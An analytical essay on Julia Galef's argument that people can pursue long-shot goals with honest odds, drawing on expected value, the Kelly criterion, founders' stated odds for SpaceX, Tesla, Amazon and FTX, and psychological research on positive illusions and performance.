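# Motivation without self-deception: Julia Galef on pursuing long shots with honest odds

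## What does Galef argue, and when is a long shot worth taking?

Julia Galef writes about reasoning and decision-making and hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking*. She has a degree in statistics from Columbia University and in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on making decisions in work and private life. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she said she had at first expected people to reason better once they knew about cognitive biases and logical fallacies. Running the workshops changed her mind. Many people knew the fallacies but noticed them only in their opponents' reasoning, and she came to think that people mostly lacked the motivation to apply this knowledge to their own.

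Penguin Random House published Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* in April 2021. Scout mindset is her term for the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were. A scout, whose job is to draw an accurate map, may hope for a bridge where the army has to cross but will not draw one that isn't there.

Soldier mindset, which psychologists usually call motivated reasoning, is the motivation to defend what one already believes, or wants to be true, against contrary evidence. In Two Pages with MBS's *Julia Galef Transcript* (2021), Galef says she got the image from the linguist George Lakoff, who pointed out that much of the English vocabulary of argument is military, such as "shoot down" an objection and "shore up" a position. In her account, nobody is wholly a scout or a soldier. The same person can want only the truth about the address of an appointment but want to defend their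 existing beliefs about politics.

Galef argues that people fall into soldier mindset because it gives them comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuasiveness, a good image and a sense of belonging. Chapter 8, "Motivation Without Self-Deception", deals with morale, meaning the drive to attempt hard things and stick with them. She says in Noahpinion's interview *Julia Galef* that soldier mindset does have benefits, but people overestimate them and can usually get them in other ways.

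### The self-belief model

In the chapter, Galef argues against a theory of motivation she calls the self-belief model. Lui quotes her definition in *Self-belief vs. the odds*: people who convince themselves they will succeed will attempt hard things and persist through setbacks, "such that eventually your optimism will be self-fulfilling".

Galef encountered the model when she was young and considering a career in the theatre, and asked experienced stage actors about the odds. One successful actor told her to "screw the odds", saying that everything in life is a risk and that worrying about failure brings it on. Another friend in show business said the profession was very hard but that this was not necessarily a reason to stay out, and asked whether acting was the only career she could be excited about. Galef could imagine several others and expected to discover more at college. The odds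 were poor. Lui reports that about 17,000 of the 49,000 members of the American stage actors' union were working in 2013, at a median income of $7,500.

The successful actor had a point, though. Nobody gets a part without auditioning, and an actor who expects rejection may audition badly. Many people who back or run companies believe something similar. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, once suggested to a venture capitalist that founders could draw motivation from a good bet. The venture capitalist replied that this never works and that founders need to believe completely in their startup. Defenders of self-belief often add that a leader has to sound certain to win followers. Galef answers them by separating epistemic confidence, how sure someone is that a claim is true, from social confidence, how self-assured they act. She argues that listeners respond mostly to social confidence,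 so a person can be frank about the odds and still persuade.

Optimism can be partly self-fulfilling and still be inaccurate. Suppose total conviction makes an actor work harder, and the extra work raises the chance of a lasting career from 5% to 8%. The conviction has helped, but an actor who is certain of success still overestimates the chance by 92 percentage points. An honest forecast can also take the effort into account ("8%, if I work as hard as I can"). Both sides can agree that effort raises the odds, so the remaining dispute is whether someone who believes the 8% will put in that effort.

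### What accurate odds are good for

Galef begins her case against the self-belief model by going through several uses for the odds that a person gives up by refusing to look at them, according to *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a detailed summary on the forum LessWrong.

Galef starts with the choice between goals. The actor who gives the advice skips this step and assumes that the listener has already settled on acting. Galef's other friend was asking about the alternatives, and the answer depended on how many she had and how much she liked them. In a passage that Lui quotes, Galef writes that long odds might be worth it for someone with more talent or "a more singular passion for acting", but that weighing these factors requires an accurate picture of the odds.

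Lui draws a compromise from this, in which people judge their odds honestly before they commit and then believe in themselves afterwards. Galef would not accept it, because the next use she gives for the odds is adapting the plan after committing to it. Her example is Shellye Archambeau, an American technology executive. In The Future Organization's *Shellye Archambeau Transcript* (2020), Archambeau says that she decided at 16 to become a chief executive and from then on asked how to "improve my odds". She went to Wharton because it was the top business school, and then to IBM because technology was growing and IBM led it.

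By the time the dot-com bubble burst, Shellye Archambeau had climbed a long way and wanted to run a major technology company. According to *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter account in the archive of the forum The Motte, she saw that Silicon Valley was now full of sought-after executives competing for the same posts. She still aimed to run a technology company, but no longer required it to be a top one. Zaplet, which was close to bankruptcy, hired her as chief executive. Masters of Scale's *Shellye Archambeau take bigger risks* describes the complex merger and change of business that followed, and the company's growth into MetricStream, a leading supplier of governance and risk software. The Motte reviewer puts the company at more than $400 million. One success picked by an author proves little about how often such changes of plan succeed, but it shows how one can work. Archambeau lost none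 of her drive when she admitted that her chances had fallen, and admitting it led her to a job she could get.

Accurate odds also help a person decide how much money, time or reputation to risk. Even when a gamble is worth taking, a person can be reckless by staking too much on it, for example by mortgaging the house instead of putting in a year's savings.

The last benefit is emotional. Someone who expects every venture to succeed will be shocked by each failure and may take it as a verdict on themselves. Giving the venture one chance in ten means having already pictured the failure and accepted the risk, and Galef calls the result equanimity. She recommends judging oneself by the quality of one's bets, since the outcome of any one bet depends partly on luck.

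All of this requires a probability, and people are not used to putting numbers on their hopes. They can start with the base rate, which is how often similar attempts succeed, and adjust it for what is special about their case. Galef also offers a test for turning a vague feeling into a probability. A person chooses between two bets that each pay $100. One pays if self-driving cars reach the market within a year, and the other pays if the person draws the one grey ball from a bag of four. Someone who prefers the bet on cars thinks there is more than a 25% chance that they will arrive in time. If the person prefers to draw from the bag of four, but would choose the cars over a bag with one grey ball in eight, their estimate is between 12.5% and 25%.

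The aim is to be calibrated, so that things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Galef's book contains a quiz for checking this. The software designer Andy Matuschak posted his results on a page of reading notes titled *The Scout Mindset*. He got 56% of the answers he marked 55% sure right and 100% of those he marked 85%, so he was underconfident at the upper end. A founder or an actor has a much harder time finding out whether their "10%" means 10%, because they get only a few large results in a lifetime, while a quiz gives feedback over many questions.

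### A bet worth taking

What replaces the promise of success, in Galef's account, is the thought "this is a bet worth taking". She explains it with expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If a venture succeeds with probability *p*, brings a gain *G* when it succeeds and costs a loss *L* when it fails, then

expected value = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

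Galef gives the example, in the Clearer Thinking interview, of a die roll that wins $1,000 on a six and costs $1 on any other number. The expected value is 1/6 × $1,000 − 5/6 × $1, or about $166 a roll, although the player loses five times out of six. Anybody would take this bet without needing to believe that a six was coming.

The formula also shows how exact the odds have to be. A bet breaks even when *p* equals *L* / (*G* + *L*), which for the die game is 1/1,001. The player could overestimate the chance of winning by a factor of a hundred and still be right to roll. Galef concedes that starting a company is far messier, since one has to guess at the probabilities and at what success and failure would be worth, and she defends only a rough mental estimate. A rough estimate is enough when the gain is very large and the loss tolerable, and overconfidence (giving one's own success a higher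 probability than the evidence supports) doesn't change whether to take such a bet. In closer cases it can. If the gain from success is three times the loss from failure, the break-even point is 25%, and a person who reads a true 15% as 40% will take a bet that loses on average.

Whether a long shot is worth taking therefore depends largely on whether failure would be tolerable. The founders Galef cites, including Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, had each thought about what failure would be like and decided they could live with it. For someone with debts or dependants, the same failure has a larger *L*, so the same odds can make a bad bet.

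### Does luck even out?

A bet with positive expected value comes out ahead on average, but any single bet can still fail. Galef's answer is to keep making such bets. The Motte reviewer quotes her as saying that the variance, the spread of results that luck produces, will then "mostly wash out in the long run". In the interview she compares this to an investment portfolio. Investors stay calm when many of their holdings fail because they expect the whole to grow, and a person can build a similar portfolio over time by pursuing one venture after another.

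For the die game she is plainly right. One roll has an expected gain of $166 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $373, so luck swamps the average. Over 100 rolls the average gain per roll is still $166, and its standard deviation has shrunk to $37. (The spread of the total winnings keeps growing, to about $3,700, but the expected total has grown much faster, to about $16,600.)

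Long shots in a career differ because a person gets so few of them. If a serious attempt takes seven years, a working life has room for five or six. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries at 10% each is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five tries and doesn't pass one half until the seventh.

Assuming that attempts are independent is generous. Greenberg points out that people learn from each attempt, which would raise the later odds. But the attempts also have things in common that don't change, above all the person making them. Suppose someone says "10%" because they think it equally likely that they have a gift for this kind of work, with a 20% chance at each try, or that they have no chance at all. Their first try does have a 10% chance, but later tries add less than the simple formula suggests.

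| Number of tries | At least one success, independent 10% chances | At least one success, 20% or 0% with equal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 7 | 52% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 22 | 90% | 50% |

In that uncertain case, failures are also evidence about whether the person has the gift. After five in a row, the chance that they have it has dropped from 50% to about 25%, and the honest odds for a sixth try are about 5%. Whether the sixth try is still a good bet depends on the prize, but someone determined to believe in success will not consider that question.

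A large prize is not enough to make the long-run argument work. A bet with a 10% chance of paying back a hundred times the stake has an expected profit of nine times the stake and a standard deviation of thirty times the stake. Over seven such bets of equal size, the average profit still has a standard deviation of about eleven stakes, which is more than the expected profit. Reducing that spread to a tenth of the expected profit would take about 1,100 bets. A venture fund with many holdings can go some way towards that, but a person can't make enough large attempts to do the same. The small bets of ordinary life, such as job applications and awkward requests, are numerous enough for Galef's claim to hold.

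In a life with five or six big attempts, luck won't necessarily average out, and quite likely none of them will succeed. Galef's equanimity can survive this, but it can't depend on the long run. The chapter's closing heading, "Coming to terms with the risk", seems to offer a sounder basis. A person should be able to accept each bet's failure even if no later success makes up for it.

### How much to stake

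Repetition helps only those who can afford to go on betting, which is why the size of the stake matters as much as the odds. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for bettors whose winnings and losses compound. Let *p* be the chance of winning and *b* the net gain for each unit staked. A bettor who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + *bf* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Since results multiply from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

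*p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

and this is greatest when

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

For a 10% chance of a hundredfold return, *b* is 99, and the rule gives 0.1 − 0.9/99, or about 9% of one's wealth. A win then multiplies the bettor's wealth by ten, and a loss reduces it by about 9%. The bettor has a 48% chance of losing the first seven bets, but would still have about half the original sum and could keep betting.

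Someone who stakes everything in both rounds has a 99% chance of ruin and a 1% chance of winning twice and ending up ten thousand times richer. By expected value alone, this looks even better than staking less, because expected wealth grows tenfold each round and a hundredfold over two, but all of that expected wealth comes from the 1% chance of winning twice.

Kelly's rule also supports Galef's point about stakes more strongly than the intuition behind it does. A bettor who follows the rule but believes the same 10% bet has a 50% chance of winning will stake about half of their wealth each time. Each bet has a positive expected value at the true odds. Yet over a long series the bettor's wealth shrinks by about a fifth per bet, because the rare wins cannot make up for the repeated halvings. The bettor was right to bet, but the mistaken belief made the stakes large enough to turn a profitable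 series into a losing one.

The formula applies only loosely to careers. Years are harder to divide than money, and someone who spends 9% of their working week founding a company can't expect the same odds as someone who does it full time. But it is still important to be able to try again. A founder can set a date for stopping, keep some savings out of the company and stay on good terms with a former employer. Each of these reduces what the founder stands to lose without reducing the effort they put into the attempt.

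### The limits Galef sets

Galef holds that most people would be better off being somewhat more truthful with themselves than they are by default, but she does not claim that accuracy always helps. In another interview, Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, she said that some advocates of rationality do claim this and that she had never heard an adequate defence of it. She told Clearer Thinking that she could not promise anyone a better result from scout mindset in a given situation.

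She also says that expected value plays a limited role in motivation. On an ordinary working day, she says, people are driven by more immediate things, such as last week's milestone, the product due to ship on Friday, or tomorrow's presentation. Expected value matters when they are deciding whether to take on a long shot, and again when they step back to judge their choices so far.

This partly answers a complaint Matuschak makes about the chapter. Matuschak thinks Galef mostly shows why self-deception is a bad way to motivate oneself, and that the liberating effect she claims for truth-seeking doesn't sustain morale as self-deception does. If milestones provide daily motivation, the calculation doesn't have to. But milestones are easier to come by in some kinds of work than in others. One commenter on the Noahpinion interview had been a graduate student in mathematics, where the work is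 to try many proof strategies that probably won't succeed in order to find the few that do. The commenter loved the subject but found this very dispiriting, and suspected that most people have a much harder time motivating themselves for an unlikely but worthwhile gamble than fooling themselves about the odds.

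## What do the odds stated by Musk, Bezos and other founders show?

Galef best answers people who doubt that an unlikely gamble can motivate anyone by pointing to founders who worked extremely hard on companies they expected to fail. Among them, Elon Musk gave the lowest odds of success.

### Elon Musk

Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, after selling two internet companies, and became the main funder of the electric-car maker Tesla two years later. According to CBS News' *SpaceX founder Elon Musk in 2012*, he told Scott Pelley in an interview that, knowing nothing about rockets, he "would have to be insane" to think the odds favoured him. Business Insider's *Elon Musk Thought Tesla Would Probably Fail* (2014) reports that he told Pelley in a 2014 interview that he had expected Tesla to fail. When Pelley asked why he had tried, Musk answered that if something is important enough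 you should try, even when failure is the probable outcome.

In *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (Stanford eCorner, 2024), a talk at Stanford University, Musk also said he had thought SpaceX and Tesla were "maybe 10% likely" to succeed. On 12 June 2026, when SpaceX's shares began trading and investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion, he said he had given it "less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all". According to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), he added that he had told people at the time that they would probably fail.

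Musk has explained more than once why he could accept failure. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Sam Altman (2016) asked him how he found the strength to ignore people who called his plans crazy. Musk replied that he feels fear strongly, but that accepting the probabilities reduces it. With SpaceX, he had accepted that he would probably lose everything, but he thought the company might advance rocket technology a little before it failed, and another company could then "pick up the baton". He hoped that Tesla, even if it failed, could show people that an electric car need not be slow and ugly like a golf cart. In expected-value terms, he thought failure was worth something too.

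Musk started SpaceX because he thought humanity would be stuck on Earth unless somebody improved rockets. Money was not his main motive. He told Altman that starting the company would have been insane as a way to get the best return for the risk.

Galef told Clearer Thinking that Musk had also judged that failure would not ruin him personally. That is hard to reconcile with "lose everything", unless Musk meant that he could lose his fortune and still have a good life. Most people with an idea that has a one-in-ten chance of success are not in that position. In Stanford eCorner's *Space Travel is Not for the First-Time Entrepreneur* (2003), Musk advised students against following his example and said that first-time founders should choose something that needs little capital.

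### Jeff Bezos

Jeff Bezos was a vice president at a Wall Street firm in 1994 when he decided to sell books over the internet. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that he thought only about 10% of start-ups succeed at all, and that he gave himself a 30% chance. Galef says he set his own odds above the base rate because he thought he was clever and had a good idea.

By going from 10% to 30%, Bezos raised his odds almost fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7. To justify that, whatever he knew about himself and his plan had to be almost four times as common among founders who succeed as among founders who fail. He had noticed that use of the web was growing by 2,300% a year, and he had compared the top 20 mail-order businesses before choosing books. But plenty of failed founders were also clever and had a good idea.

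Bezos's parents put in a few hundred thousand dollars, a large part of their savings, after he told them there was a 70% chance they would lose it all. He then needed another million dollars. Smith (2025), in *'I had to take 60 meetings'*, reports that Bezos met about 60 possible investors and gave them the same warning. About 40 refused, and about 20 put in roughly $50,000 each.

Bezos found the low odds a relief. He told the Academy of Achievement that if failure is likely, a founder does not have to wrestle with self-doubt, and that pretending otherwise leads people to do "strange and unnatural things". He used the early money to remove the biggest risks one at a time. He had also imagined looking back at 80, and was sure he would not regret having tried and failed, but thought he might well regret never having tried.

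Three decades later, Bezos said the warning may have been "a little naive". He still thought it was true, and if anything he thought he had overestimated his odds. Even so, he had been far from certain of success.

Bezos's frankness about the odds may have put off some investors, but they had other reasons to refuse, and many began by asking what the internet was. Nobody knows how many would have accepted the same pitch without the warning. Galef collected comments from people who did invest and found that they praised his passion, energy and preparation, which she takes as evidence for her view of social confidence. But the 40 people who refused would be better placed to say whether the odds put them off.

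In a review of Galef's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also repeats her example of Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin said he had "never had 100% confidence" in cryptocurrency as a sector, but someone who is 95% sure could say the same.

### What the examples can prove

Bezos built a great company without being certain it would succeed, so the venture capitalist who told Greenberg that founders have to believe completely in their startup was wrong, at least if that was meant as a universal rule. Bezos is a good counterexample because he gave his warning to dozens of people who had a financial reason to remember it.

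But a handful of successes cannot settle whether certainty usually helps, as a defender of self-belief might still claim. Suppose 100 founders each correctly give themselves a 10% chance, and ten succeed. Journalists interview those ten because their modest forecasts make a good story, while few people hear of the 90 who were just as honest and failed. A reader who saw only the interviews could not tell whether honest odds had helped these founders or held them back.

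The same problem affects the venture capitalist's experience. Suppose that besides those 100 founders there are 900 who are certain they will succeed, and that certainty makes them careless and halves their chances of success to 5%. Ten of the honest founders and 45 of the certain ones succeed. An investor who looked only at successful companies would find that more than four in five of their founders had been certain, and might conclude that certainty helps, although in this example it does harm. A fair comparison of the two attitudes must include the failures in both groups.

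### A number from after the success

Musk's case is also weaker than Bezos's because his statements quoted above all date from 2012 or later, after SpaceX first reached orbit in September 2008. A founder who has won against long odds may remember them as longer than they seemed at the time, partly because that makes a better story.

Earlier interviews partly support him. In SpaceNews' *The Six Million Dollar Man* (2003), he said he wanted to be involved in something with "an outside chance of doing some good". The same year, in HobbySpace's *Interview with Elon Musk*, he joked that if nothing else SpaceX was committed to failing in a new way. Reminded of the line in a 2007 television interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said "we're committed to succeed, really", but added that he hoped a failure would at least help others make fewer mistakes. In June 2008 he called starting a rocket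 company "pretty risky" in The Henry Ford's *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk* (2009).

So Musk was talking about failure and its consolations well before he succeeded. But he doesn't give the 10% figure in any of these four interviews, and "pretty risky" could describe a venture with a 50% chance of success.

Jim Cantrell, an aerospace engineer who began working with Musk on space projects in 2001, remembers him differently. In an account reprinted in Farnam Street's *Elon Musk and the Question of Overconfidence*, Cantrell wrote that Musk "cannot conceive of failure" and that this trait, more than intelligence or hard work, explains Musk's success. Cantrell had left SpaceX because he could not see it succeeding.

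Galef knows the remark and thinks such people mistook Musk's confident manner for certainty about the outcome. That is plausible, and Musk's own words from 2003 are evidence against Cantrell's view. But the explanation is also convenient, because it could be used to dismiss any witness who thought Musk was certain. Cantrell left, but he and Musk may have held similar views of the odds and decided differently because Musk cared more about the goal and could better bear a loss. On Galef's account, both decisions may have been right.

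### Was Musk underconfident?

Greenberg suggested to Galef that Musk had been underconfident, judging by his record. If each of the two companies had a one in ten chance of success and the outcomes were independent, both would succeed only one time in a hundred. Galef had wondered about this too, and tentatively agreed, at least about SpaceX.

But the two companies' fortunes were closely linked. In 2008 SpaceX had lost its first three rockets, and Tesla's financing round fell apart as the recession pushed General Motors and Chrysler towards bankruptcy. Both companies nearly failed that year, and both depended on Musk's money and judgement. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that both would succeed could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on how strongly their outcomes were linked.

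Selection also limits what Musk's success can show about his odds. Galef included him in her book because he succeeded, and she would not have done so otherwise, whatever the true chance. If a stranger picked at random gave a venture 10% and it succeeded, that would be some evidence that the estimate was too low, because success would have been five times as likely if the true chance had been 50%. The near-collapse of 2008 is more informative, and it suggests that Musk's odds really were poor.

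It is also unclear what outcome the 10% referred to. Galef takes it to mean reaching orbit, which SpaceX has done hundreds of times. At the stock-market debut Musk spoke of "succeeding at all", which sounds more like the company surviving. His stated purpose was to help people settle on other planets, and nobody can yet say whether he has succeeded at that. Galef concedes that Musk never seems to have defined success for Tesla precisely either.

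The base rate depends on which projects are counted. *First flight success isn't the whole story* (Hill, 2006) discusses a list of orbital rockets, slightly more than half of which had succeeded on their first launch. Hill points out that the list mixes new designs with rockets based on older ones. More importantly for Musk's estimate, the list leaves out every project that never got a rocket to the launch pad. HobbySpace named several private ventures from the 1970s to the 1990s that had all fallen short, including Conestoga, AMROC and Beal Aerospace. For a new company with no rocket, 10% looks like a reasonable guess.

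### Certainty, defiance and deadlines

Altman has made the best-known case for the opposite attitude. He was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator when he interviewed Musk, and now runs OpenAI. In his 2019 essay *How to Be Successful*, he wrote that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion". In a passage that Lui quotes, he recalls touring the SpaceX factory and seeing a "look of absolute certainty" on Musk's face when Musk talked about sending large rockets to Mars.

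Musk's own words about Mars were more careful. When Altman asked him in 2016 for the odds of a colony, he said they were "pretty good", then explained that he was certain success was "one of the possible outcomes". A few years earlier he had not been sure even of that. Someone can be certain that a thing is possible without being certain that it will happen, and a visitor judging by the look on their face could easily miss the difference. Altman adds that self-belief needs self-awareness, and that truth-seeking separates self-belief from self-delusion.

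Musk's behaviour in 2008 is harder to fit to Galef's picture. Before the first launch, he had said that three failures in a row would probably end the company. In May 2008, after two failures, he told SpaceNews that this had been a "stupid comment" and that he would never give up. He put the third flight's odds of success at 85 to 90%, but it failed in August. When asked that month how he stayed optimistic, he dismissed both optimism and pessimism with an expletive and said "we're going to make it happen" (Mollman, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen on Tesla and SpaceX*).

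Taken literally, that answer is a refusal to forecast. Musk was saying what he meant to do, and people can be fully determined while unsure of the result. He also had reasons to carry on. New customers had signed up after the second failure. In IEEE Spectrum's *Risky Business*, he explains that the only change the rocket needed after the third was a few more seconds between shutting down the main engine and separating the stages. The fourth flight reached orbit. In the same piece, he says he would never give up while he believed there was "a reasonable chance of success", a condition Galef could accept.

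Still, he seems to have been less frank with his staff than with interviewers. Before the fourth flight he told them that if it failed there would be a fifth, and after that a sixth. He later admitted that the company was nearly out of money and that a fourth failure would have been "absolutely game over". Branden Spikes, who ran SpaceX's computer systems, remembered him as very optimistic and praised him, in Business Insider's *What it was like when Elon Musk successfully launched a SpaceX rocket*, for not burdening people with such worries. Perhaps Musk expected to find more money. But if he knew how close the company was to failing, he kept morale up by hiding the odds, which Galef argues leaders don't need to do.

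His forecasts of dates have been consistently too optimistic.

| Forecast | Told to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003: first rocket ready by the end of the year | SpaceNews | First launch in March 2006 |
| June 2008: cargo to the space station within two years | The Henry Ford | 2012 |
| June 2008: carrying people within four years | The Henry Ford | 2020 |
| June 2008: heavy rocket operating within six years | The Henry Ford | First launch in 2018 |
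| September 2016: people going to Mars in about ten years | Altman | Nobody has gone |

He hedged some of these forecasts, the Mars one most of all. In May 2025 he gave a 50% chance that SpaceX would launch an uncrewed Starship, its largest rocket, to Mars at the end of 2026. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rings the bell on its Nasdaq debut* (2026), the company was still aiming in June 2026 to get Starship into orbit that year. This left very little time to prepare a flight to Mars, which would also need refuelling in space. A miss would not by itself show that 50% was too high, since half of all forecasts made at 50% should miss. But all five dates in the table were too early, and a well-calibrated forecaster's dates should be too late about as often as too early.

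Musk may set early dates to put pressure on his engineers, in which case the dates are closer to targets than to beliefs. They can still cause problems if he also budgets by them. A rocket that takes three extra years to reach the launch pad means three extra years of wages, and in 2008 the money almost ran out. A founder can be realistic about whether a company will survive but too optimistic about next year's schedule, so the 10% estimate does not show that Musk was well calibrated in general.

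### Sam Bankman-Fried

In his 2021 review, Alexander added Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to Galef's list. According to a profile Alexander had read, Bankman-Fried had put his chances of success at only 20% to 25%. At the time, he looked like another founder who had succeeded after giving himself low odds.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay, because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

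Bankman-Fried had been open about his appetite for risk. In a March 2022 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, by creating a second one elsewhere, and a 49% chance of losing everything. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new worlds did not affect one another. When Cowen objected that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

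Each round of that game raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who looks only at expected value will never stop. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. A bettor following Kelly's rule for money at the same odds would stake 2% of the total each time.

None of this requires overconfidence. Bankman-Fried's estimate of 20% to 25% may have been fair when he made it, but it did not limit what he later put at risk. Galef's founders asked whether failure would be tolerable, but asking this protects other people only if the founder counts their losses too. Musk began SpaceX with his own fortune. Bezos took other people's money, but he told potential investors they would probably lose it, and 40 of them declined. FTX's customers thought they were making deposits, and nobody had told them the odds.

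## Do people fare better when they overrate their chances?

Stories about successful founders cannot show whether overconfidence usually helps, because they leave out the founders who failed. Psychologists and economists have studied larger groups of mostly ordinary people. Some asked whether people who overrate themselves are happier, others whether they perform better, and a few whether they are more willing to attempt hard things and persist. Galef's chapter is about attempting and persisting, but defenders of self-belief often rely on research on happiness.

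### Happiness

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists regarded an accurate view of oneself as part of mental health. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed earlier research and argued that healthy people hold what they called positive illusions and benefit from them. These are views of oneself, one's control or one's future that are more favourable than the facts warrant. Most people think they drive better than others, for example, and people feel more in control of a dice game when they throw the dice themselves. Mildly depressed people showed less of this bias.

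Taylor and Brown acknowledged that most of the evidence linking illusions to happiness was correlational. But they cited an experiment in which researchers led people to attribute their success or failure at a task either to themselves or to the task. Those who took credit for success, or blamed the task for failure, reported better moods.

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, argued that this view had been widely accepted and needed closer scrutiny. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, complaining that their critics had focused on three pages about how common illusions are and neglected the later section on the benefits of illusions. Block and Colvin (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, wrote that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to draw their own conclusions.

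Galef calls the happiness research "fatally flawed" in a passage that *Book Review* quotes. She objects that many questionnaires count a positive belief as an illusion without checking the facts. One measure that Taylor and Brown cite, the Self-Deception Questionnaire, includes the question "Do you ever feel guilty?" and counts a denial as self-deception, on the assumption that everyone feels guilty sometimes. People who scored high on it were less depressed. But guilt is a common symptom of depression, so happy people who truthfully reported little guilt would also have scored as self-deceivers.

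A later review, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), combined 299 samples totaling about 127,000 participants. People with more inflated views of themselves reported better moods, more satisfaction with life and less depression, with an overall correlation of 0.18. Galef was right that few researchers had checked self-ratings against the facts. Only 25 of the 237 studies behind that figure used an outside standard, such as an intelligence test or the opinion of acquaintances. But those 25 studies gave a correlation of 0.20, so the lack of checks in the other studies does not explain the result.

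In six studies, mental-health experts judged how well adjusted the participants were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with self-enhancement, so the link isn't only a result of self-enhancers overrating their own happiness too. In ten studies that followed people over time, inflated self-views predicted slightly better adjustment later, even after allowing for initial adjustment. These effects are modest (a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people), but Galef goes too far in dismissing the research.

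The cause of the benefit is harder to identify. Suppose two people have the same test score, but one rates her own intelligence much higher than the other rates hers. She counts as the self-enhancer, and if she is also happier, the reason could be that she overrates herself or that she thinks well of herself. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, separated these explanations by looking at self-views and tested ability together. If overrating oneself helped, then among people who think equally well of themselves, the less able should be better off, because they overrate themselves more.

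In five studies with 2,823 participants, a good opinion of oneself was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment, whether or not it was accurate. The evidence generally went against both the idea that accuracy is best and Baumeister's (1989) proposal that people function best with a slight to moderate illusion.

This result doesn't fully support either side, because neither being wrong nor being right about themselves seemed to be what made people better off. Someone who already judges their ability accurately can only think better of themselves by becoming less accurate. But these self-views were about reasoning and vocabulary, and a person can think highly of their own mind while giving their company poor odds, as Bezos did.

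Forecasts are closer to Galef's subject, and people who forecast accurately do better. *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be* (2021), by the economists David de Meza and Chris Dawson, used a British survey that asked the same 1,601 people every year for 18 years whether they expected to be better or worse off financially a year later, and checked each forecast against the next year's answers. Long-run well-being was 13.5% lower among the most optimistic than among the realists, and 21.8% lower among the most pessimistic. De Meza and Dawson suggest that repeated disappointment and poor decisions may explain the optimists' lower well-being. But they compared different people, so a third factor may have made some people both unhappy and bad at forecasting.

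Galef objects to self-deception because it damages people's judgement, even if it also makes them happy. She told Noahpinion that she was willing to believe it can make people happy, at least temporarily, though not because of the academic research.

### Performance

Many people think the right amount of optimism depends on its purpose. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, gave 80 people stories about characters such as Jane, who had invested in a new business, and stated each character's true chance of success. Participants thought a character with important decisions to make should know the true figure, but one who needed motivation to work hard should overestimate it by about eight percentage points. Lui draws much the same compromise from Galef's chapter.

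The researchers then tested whether the extra optimism improves results. After a short practice round, they randomly told each person that they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the answers right in the real test. Other participants, who knew about this arrangement, predicted how each group would score. The table shows the optimistic group's lead over the pessimistic one, in percentage points.

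| Test | Lead in the score people expected for themselves | Lead that observers predicted | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Maths, online | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Maths, in person at Berkeley | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| Maths, online again | 16 | 15 | −7 |

None of the small leads in the first three tests was statistically significant. In the last test the pessimistic group did better, probably because its members happened to be slightly better at maths. The observers had expected a large benefit every time, even though they could win money for accurate predictions.

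Confidence may help a little more over a longer period. Hawrot, Gnambs and Lockl (2025), in *The accuracy of performance judgements and academic achievement*, studied about 10,000 German schoolchildren who took a maths test, judged how well they had done and took another test two years later. The accuracy of their judgements was not linked to their later scores. Children who judged themselves more favourably did somewhat better, especially if they were already good at maths, but their earlier scores mattered much more. Neither accuracy nor error seemed to help in itself, as in the research on happiness.

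Overconfidence seems to cost founders more. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019), De Meza, Dawson and two other economists used the same British survey to follow people who left paid jobs to start businesses. They measured people's optimism while they were still employees, again by comparing their financial forecasts with what happened. Those with above-average optimism later earned about 30% less from their businesses than those with below-average optimism.

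That gap could arise even if optimism made no one worse at running a business. An optimist will start a business that a realist with the same prospects would turn down, so optimists' businesses will be weaker on average from the start. This supports Galef's view that people need accurate odds when choosing what to attempt, but it leaves open whether founders who have already started would do better if they were certain of success.

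### When belief changes the odds

Optimism has a clearer effect on how long people keep trying than on how well they do. In a later experiment, Tenney and colleagues found that it made people more persistent but improved their performance less than others expected. They also describe an earlier study of 64 undergraduates in which false feedback about ability affected how many problems the students worked through but not how many they got right.

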